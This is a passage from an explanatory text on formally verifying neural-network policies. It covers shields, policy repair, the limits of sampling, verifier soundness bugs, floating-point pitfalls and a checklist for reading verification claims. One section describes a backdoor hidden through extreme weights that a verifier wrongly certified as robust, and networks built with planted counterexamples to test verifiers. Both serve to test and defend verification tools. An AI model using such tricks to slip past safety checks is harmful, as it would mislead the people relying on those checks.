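The penalty is almost 1 for limits of −2 and 2, and almost −1 for limits of 1 and 3, which keep the unit active. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead penalises an undecided unit by its distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u. A unit with limits of −3 and 0.1 gets a penalty of only 0.1, because a small shift would make it always inactive.

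Xiao and colleagues tested their penalty on image classifiers. On handwritten digits, it cut the number of undecided ReLUs to 16% and made verification 65 times faster, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Simpler changes helped even more. Pushing weights towards zero and deleting the smallest ones raised the share of images with a robustness proof from 19% to 89%, even though the time limit per image was two minutes instead of an hour. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

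Their results on colour photographs show that a network can become easier to verify without becoming more robust:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unchanged images | 50.7% | 40.5% |
| Correct under an attack | 31.3% | 26.8% |
| Proved robust | 7.1% | 20.3% |

The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two rows. Without the penalty, it could be from 7.1% to 31.3%, because the verifier often ran out of time. The penalty narrowed the range to 20.3% to 26.8%, but raised the network's error rate on unchanged images by ten percentage points.

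### Repairing a policy

An engineer who would rather correct a trained policy than start again can add the counterexamples to the training data, each with the right action, and continue training. Correcting one decision this way can change others, because every weight affects the network's output for many inputs.

The two-unit network from earlier sections has this problem. Its margin of braking over accelerating is

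m = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + c

where x₁ is the closing speed and x₂ the nearness of the obstacle. Suppose the car must brake whenever x₂ is at least 0.1, and accelerate whenever x₂ is at most 0.05, because the road is then clear. The network starts with c = −0.25, and the engineer changes only c:

| c | Brakes near obstacles | Accelerates on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | fails at (0, 0.2) | holds |
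| −0.15 | fails at (0, 0.1) | holds |
| −0.05 | holds | fails at (0.5, 0.05) |

The first change corrects the original counterexample but leaves another. The second makes the braking rule true everywhere but breaks the rule about clear roads, which held before. No value of c satisfies both rules, because one requires c to be above −0.1 and the other requires it to be below, so the engineer would have to change other weights too. Proofs about the old network don't apply to a repaired one, so a verifier has to check every property again after any repair.

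Some repair methods edit the weights directly and guarantee that the outputs for given inputs or input regions meet stated constraints. But in a closed loop, it may be unclear which decision needs to change. The fast car from the first section, which coasts to the 20-metre mark and then brakes, hits the obstacle at step 65. It is already braking by then, so blocking its last action would not prevent the crash. To stop in time, it would have to start braking by step 26, almost two seconds before the crash.

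*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and take one action in each. When the reachable sets contain a failure, ReachECO searches for a different action at that step that keeps the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. It repeats this until it finds a repair or reaches the start.

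The repair then changes the actions only in the affected cells. Two failures can require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO must find a set of changes that satisfies all the repairs together. It then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The repair must continue until the whole run is safe. If the car brakes two steps earlier, for example, it avoids the original policy's crash at step 65 but hits the obstacle at step 66.

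Kresse and colleagues prove that the repair method ReachECO always finishes and that any repaired controller it certifies is safe for the verified time. They point out that methods based on further training usually have no guarantee of finishing. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in two dimensions. But it can return "unknown", because its reachable sets are over-approximations and it may not try every action.

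### Masks and shields

A shield blocks a policy's dangerous actions at run time without changing the policy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a list of allowed actions for each state. The shield lets the policy take any action on the list.

When a policy chooses among a few discrete actions, the shield can be an action mask, which removes the blocked actions before the policy picks the highest-scoring one left. For continuous actions, the shield can be a projection, which replaces a blocked action with an allowed one, for example the nearest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a policy training behind a shield should learn from the action the machine carries out, not only from the one the policy proposed.

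With a finite model, a program can compute a shield by value iteration. It first finds the lowest achievable probability of failure from each state. From these values it calculates the risk of each action, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The shield then allows only actions with a risk below a chosen threshold. For the delivery robot with the actions "drive on" and "steer back", the risks are:

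| State | Action | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| On the path | drive on | 1.1% |
| On the path | steer back | 5.9% |
| Drifted off | steer back | 10.6% |
| Drifted off | drive on | 20% |

With a threshold of 15%, the shield blocks only driving on after the robot has drifted off. The robot's total risk can still exceed 15%. A policy that always steers back uses only allowed actions but fails with probability 25%, like the robot with the worst sensor errors in the section on perturbations. A threshold of 5% would leave no allowed action once the robot has drifted off. The shield would then need a fallback, such as taking the least risky action, even though that action exceeds the threshold.

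Both problems disappear if the threshold is zero and the starting state has zero risk. A zero-risk action leads only to states that also have a zero-risk action, so the shield always has an action to allow. Even a badly trained policy is therefore safe in the model. The stopping-distance rule for the car is a shield of this kind.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automates the calculation for small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal on slippery ground without sliding into lava. The software writes a PRISM model of the grid, computes the risk of every action in every state, and turns the result into a mask. The paper describes policies trained without a shield and with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which determine how far the agent has to stay from the lava.

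A shield can allow a fatal action if its model is wrong. For example, if the model assumes that a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping-distance rule lets the car coast until it is about 34 metres from the obstacle. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 metres per second, even though the shield worked as designed.

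Several recent methods allow for errors in the model. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from recorded data, using intervals for the transition probabilities. It proves that, with a chosen level of confidence, the shield allows only actions that meet the safety threshold in the real system. The shield may also block safe actions. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blocks fewer safe actions as the learned model improves. It permits exactly the policies that are safe in every version of the environment that the learned model allows.

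A shield also needs the system's current state as input. If a camera image fits several states, the shield needs a list of allowed actions for each combination of them, and ten possible states have 1,023 combinations. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests computing the lists only for combinations that come up during use.

For large models, which have a similar problem, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shields that look only a limited number of steps ahead. The limit must be long enough for an action's consequences to appear. If the fast car takes the coasting step that makes a crash unavoidable and then brakes fully, it crashes 58 steps later. A shield that looked only 50 steps ahead would allow the coasting step.

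### What sampling can show

When a proof isn't feasible, an engineer can run the policy many times and count violations. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 runs, this falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. So if 10,000 runs produce no violations, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 0.03%.

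Sampling needs no equations for the environment and no bounds on the network, so it works for large networks and complicated simulators. But the result is much weaker than a proof:

- **It allows violations.** A probability of 0.03% could mean 300 failures in a million runs, whereas a proof rules out every failure within its assumptions.
- **It depends on the sampling distribution.** Samples from dry roads say nothing about wet ones, and rare states may never appear. A proof treats rare and common states alike.
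- **It depends on what counts as a sample.** If the 10,000 samples are single decisions, the limit of 0.03% applies to each decision. Over a run of 200 such decisions, the probability of at least one violation could be as high as 6%.
- **It requires independent samples.** Successive states in one run resemble each other, so 50 runs of 200 steps are not 10,000 independent samples.

Repeated testing can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose an engineer retrains a policy 20 times and tests each version on 10,000 new samples. If every version has a violation probability of 0.03%, about one of them will pass by luck. The engineer should therefore choose a version first and then test it on fresh samples.

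A search for failures that finds none supports an even weaker claim. Manganaris and colleagues call this approach falsification and note that it is good at finding bugs but offers weaker guarantees than formal verification. The search picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so its tests are not random samples and the formula above does not apply.

The number of samples needed also grows quickly as the required probability falls. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below one in a billion, an engineer would need about three billion samples with no violations.

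## Judging a claim that a policy has been verified

The main result in a verification report is often one line, such as "the car never accelerates within 20 metres of an obstacle: holds". That line may be false because the verifier made a mistake, or true but useless because the proof is about a different system from the one on the road. Once it is clear that the query matches the requirement, a reader can check for both problems without having run the verifier.

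### Was the verifier right?

A verifier that uses a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. In the 2023 annual competition, Marabou reported a proof for every property it was asked to check on a set of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same kind of architecture as language models. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou relied on.

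Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, cite this case as a reason to test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to give the wrong answer, by a small margin, at chosen inputs near the edge of the permitted region, and to resist attacks everywhere else so that a verifier could not find the planted inputs by a simple search. They then ran strong attacks on the networks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and 206 counterexamples stayed hidden. A verifier that reports "holds" for a region containing one of these counterexamples is wrong, whatever other tools report.

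The test exposed false proofs by three well-known verifiers. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported all nine properties as proved when they split on units. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of an image with its average. It treated neighbouring blocks as never overlapping, but in these networks they did overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 questions on three other networks, and the exact cause is still unknown.

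The pooling bug shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. SuperSimple and the closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach build on the same library, so checking the result with either would have added little evidence. PyRAT gave no false proofs in this test.

The competition now includes a version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every question in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any answer of "holds" probably meant a bug. The original benchmark also includes questions without planted counterexamples, so that developers don't know the right answers in advance.

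SAT ReLU, the benchmark that turns logical formulas into networks, also has known answers. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution and half do not, so it can reveal false alarms as well as false proofs. But all its networks are fully connected with a single hidden layer, so it could not have revealed the pooling bug. A test is useful evidence only if it includes the kinds of layer the policy uses.

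### What the competition's wrong answers mean

For most other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers, so a false "holds" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report this number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples for each tool in the 2026 regular track:

| Tool | Wrong or missing counterexample | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
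| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The list has no entries for the other five tools, which include Vibecheck and PyRAT. The count combines false proofs, which are dangerous, with violations reported without a valid counterexample, which mainly waste time. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The results on several benchmarks fit this explanation. For example, Agate received 17 penalties on a benchmark where exactly 17 properties fail.

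The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, nnenum and NeuralSAT each solved 183 of 186 questions, but a single penalty cut nnenum's benchmark score from 98.4 to 90.3. A tool that is wrong once in every 20 answers still gains points overall, though that error rate would be far too high for a safety claim that rests on one proof.

A tool can also earn competition points for an answer it hasn't proved. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox got credit for nine "holds" answers, which were based on sampling and which nobody refuted. No other tool proved more than eight properties there. A good competition record therefore supports trust in a tool, but it doesn't confirm any particular answer.

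### Does the proof cover the computer's arithmetic?

Many proofs apply to exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the numbers just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) are spaced 2 apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

This can invalidate a correct proof. Let the input x lie between 0.5 and 1, and let the car brake if the margin m is positive:

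- h₁ = max(0, x + 16,777,216)
- h₂ = max(0, h₁ − 16,777,216)
- m = h₂ − 0.25

In real arithmetic, h₂ equals x, so m is at least 0.25 and the car always brakes. In 32-bit arithmetic, h₁ is 16,777,216 for every x in the range, so h₂ is 0, m is −0.25, and the car never brakes.

An attacker can give a network extreme weights that training would not normally produce. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and co-authors used such weights to hide a backdoor in a network that a mixed-integer verifier then declared robust. Ordinary trained networks can also be wrongly certified. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found misclassified images inside regions that a complete verifier had certified for such networks.

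With ordinary weights, rounding matters only when the margin is tiny. Each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a unit adds 50 products whose sizes total 10, its result is off by at most about 0.00003, although later layers can amplify the error. Such an error is usually too small to cancel a proved margin of 0.1, but it might cancel one of 0.00001. The engineer can therefore check that rounding changes m by less than 0.01, then use the verifier to prove m > 0.01 instead of m > 0.

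The order of additions also matters. In 32-bit floating point, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, but adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. Two chips that add in different orders can therefore compute different scores from the same network file. The verifier's own calculations may also round. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, so a report should state which type of processor produced the proof.

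The competition faces the same difficulty when it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that met the conditions only within a tolerance. Suppose a network's lowest margin is 0.00005. One tool could correctly prove that the margin is always positive, while another returned a "counterexample" that was valid only within the tolerance. The 2026 rules separate these cases:

- The input must satisfy the precondition exactly.
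- The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime.
- If that output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and overrules any tool that answered "holds".
- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot overrule a proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not settle every borderline case, because the reference program rounds too.

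### Can somebody else check the proof?

Unlike a counterexample, a "holds" answer usually comes with nothing to check, so the reader has to trust the verifier. A proof certificate removes much of this need for trust by recording the steps of the proof in a file that a separate, much simpler program can check.

The two-unit network from the section on verifiers has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and the margin m = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.25. The verifier claims that m ≤ 0 is impossible. Its certificate could list two cases and, for each case, some inequalities to add up:

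| Case | Inequalities to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ + 0.25 ≤ 0, and −x₂ ≤ 0 twice | 0.25 ≤ 0 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ + 0.25 ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.25 ≤ 0 |

The first inequality in each row is the claimed violation, and the others come from the input limits. Both sums are false inequalities, so neither case contains a violation. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network and the precondition, and that the sums are correct. It can do this with exact fractions. Farkas' lemma guarantees that multipliers giving a false sum exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

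The checker does not have to find the cases and multipliers, which is the hard part. The pooling bug would have survived such a check only if the checker had the same mistake. But a proof with a million cases needs a very long certificate, and exact fractions describe the network over real numbers, so the check does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

Few claims come with certificates today. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing methods are tied to a particular verifier and cannot check results from most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

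### Was the right system modelled?

One modelling assumption can change the result of a verification. At ARCH-COMP 2026, the single pendulum's controller passed when it acted at fixed intervals but failed under immrax's assumption of continuous feedback.

A simpler system shows how this can happen. Let the state x change at the rate u, let the policy be u = −2x, and let x start at 1. The state must be at most 0.36 after half a second.

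| Timing of the controller | Behaviour | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| continuous | x is 0.368 after half a second | fails |
| every 0.05 seconds | x falls by 10% per step, to 0.349 | holds |
| every 1.1 seconds | each step multiplies x by −1.2 | x reaches 0 at half a second but later grows without limit |

Between readings, the controller keeps applying the action it chose for the larger x at the start of the interval, so it pushes harder than the current x requires. With short intervals, this extra push gets x below the limit in time. If the intervals are long, x still meets the requirement at half a second but overshoots so far that the system becomes unstable. A proof for one timing therefore does not apply to another, whether the intervals are made shorter or longer.

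The attitude-control benchmark shows why a reader should ask for the underlying results too. The report by Sasaki and colleagues lists this benchmark as falsified in the table for immrax, but as verified by immrax in the text. The other three tools verified it with sampled control, and the closing discussion names attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which fits the table. The organisers publish the code and the submitted results, so a reader can investigate the contradiction.

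**Delays** can undo a stability proof. The clip-controlled system from earlier sections, x′ = 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1), halves the state at every step near its target. If the policy receives each reading one step late, small states follow

xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ − xₜ₋₁

Starting from two readings of 0.5, the state swings between about −0.53 and 0.53 forever. The Lyapunov function is correct for the original system but doesn't apply to the delayed one. To cover the delay, the engineer has to include the previous reading in the state and prove stability again.

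**Quantised weights** are weights rounded to fewer bits, usually to fit a small chip. With 8 bits for values from −1 to 1, rounding can move a weight by up to about 0.004, which is 0.4% of a weight of 1 but 40% of a weight of 0.01. The safest check is to verify the rounded network. If the chip also rounds the values passed between layers, the verifier has to model that rounding too.

**Sensor models** matter most for policies that use cameras. One competition benchmark is based on a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generative network replaces the camera, producing each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Because the combined network has only these four inputs, a verifier can cover whole ranges of positions and headings. But the proof covers only images that the generator can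 produce, so it doesn't cover snow on the taxiway if the generator never learned to produce it.

### Was the policy of realistic size?

The number of parameters in the network can make a proof sound more impressive than it is. The table compares what different queries cover:

| System | Size | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH-COMP controllers | at most about 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs | a closed loop, for up to about half a minute |
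| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 parameters per network, 5 inputs | one decision, over wide ranges of states |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 parameters, 4 inputs | one decision, for generated images |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, 2 or 3 layers | one classification, with pixel changes of up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | one classification, for small changes to one image |

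Some VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few undecided units. The closed-loop controllers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but each proof about them covers a whole set of starting states and every decision that follows. A verifier that succeeds on VGG-16 therefore may not be able to prove a camera-based driving policy safe for ten seconds.

The perturbations can also be much smaller than real ones. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera may shift by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves far more than that when the robot drives over the edge of a carpet.

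#### Vision and transformers

The image generators that SobolBox attempted come from a perception benchmark. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network uses the image to estimate that distance. Each property requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. A proof covers only the distance estimate, not whether a driving policy uses it safely.

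The vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they replace the standard layer normalisation with a component that is easier to verify. The two models classify only 60% and 62% of unchanged images correctly. A proof that one of them keeps its answer under tiny pixel changes is a real result, but it falls far short of a proof about a robot policy built on a large transformer.

#### Language models

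The competition's safeNLP benchmark covers two chatbot filters, one that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden units classifies. The designers collected several rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier checks whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

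The proof doesn't cover the language model. A new rewording may fall outside the box even if a person would consider it equivalent, in which case the proof doesn't apply. The result also concerns a classifier's label, not the chatbot's reply.

The 2025 study of language models as decision-makers (see the section on finite policies) proved properties of the models' own choices, but only by visiting every reachable state of a small task. A reader who sees "verified language-model policy" should therefore check whether the proof covers the model's weights, a small network added on top of the model, or a list of states.

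Manganaris and colleagues suggest that the problem may be fundamental, because the growing complexity that makes robot policies useful also makes it harder to be confident in them.

### What do standards ask for?

A correct proof may still not meet the rules for the industry concerned. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, review the rules that matter for control systems at the particle physics laboratory. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems at all. Three newer documents do address machine learning:

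- ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks
- ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles
- ISO/IEC 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI

According to Fink and colleagues, these documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also recommend that a safety engineer derive requirements from a risk analysis, a control engineer turn them into concrete limits, and a formal methods expert write the properties for the tool. The three usually have to repeat this several times, because the same word can mean different things in their fields. Once the system passes, the engineers deploy it and keep monitoring it.

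Readers can misinterpret verification results from outside their own field. In a cooling tower at CERN, one requirement was that the network be able to run the fan within a certain range of speeds. The query stated the opposite, that every input leads to a speed outside the range. A result of "violated" therefore means that the network meets the requirement, because the counterexample is an input that produces a speed within the range. A manager who saw only "violated" in a summary would probably conclude that the controller had failed.

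The cooling-tower study checked only properties of single decisions, so its results can show which fan speeds the network may choose, but not that the water stays below a maximum temperature.

Aviation has no simple pass mark for learned policies. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for machine learning. Collins also contributed a competition benchmark in which a network estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last. Ladner and colleagues report the company's explanation that checking correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

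The benchmark illustrates such evidence. Some properties limit how much the estimate may change when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and others require it to move in the right direction when a reading rises or falls. Seven tools resolved all 62 properties, proving 45 and refuting 17. An applicant would have to explain or remove each of the 17 violations, because proving 73% of the properties does not make a component safe.

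### A checklist for the reader

| Ask for | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| The requirement in plain words and the exact query | nobody has tested the query on a known violation |
| The verifier's name, version and mode | the mode relies on sampling, or the version has known bugs |
| A proof certificate, or a second result from another tool | both tools share a library or an external solver |
| Tests with known answers | the tests leave out layer types that the policy uses |
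| The smallest proved margin | rounding errors could be as large as the margin |
| Proof that the verified file is the deployed one | somebody retrained, quantised or converted the network afterwards |
| The controller's timing | the model leaves out delays or assumes continuous feedback |
| The limits on sensor errors | the images come from a generator that nobody compared with the real camera |
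| The environment model and its error limits | the limits come from good weather or new brakes only |
| The region and length of time covered | the report gives a pass rate but does not list the undecided or excluded cases |
| The raw results and the code | the table and the text disagree |
| The standard that applies | the standard does not consider neural networks |
| A plan for monitoring and for repeating the proof | nobody has to act when an assumption stops being true |
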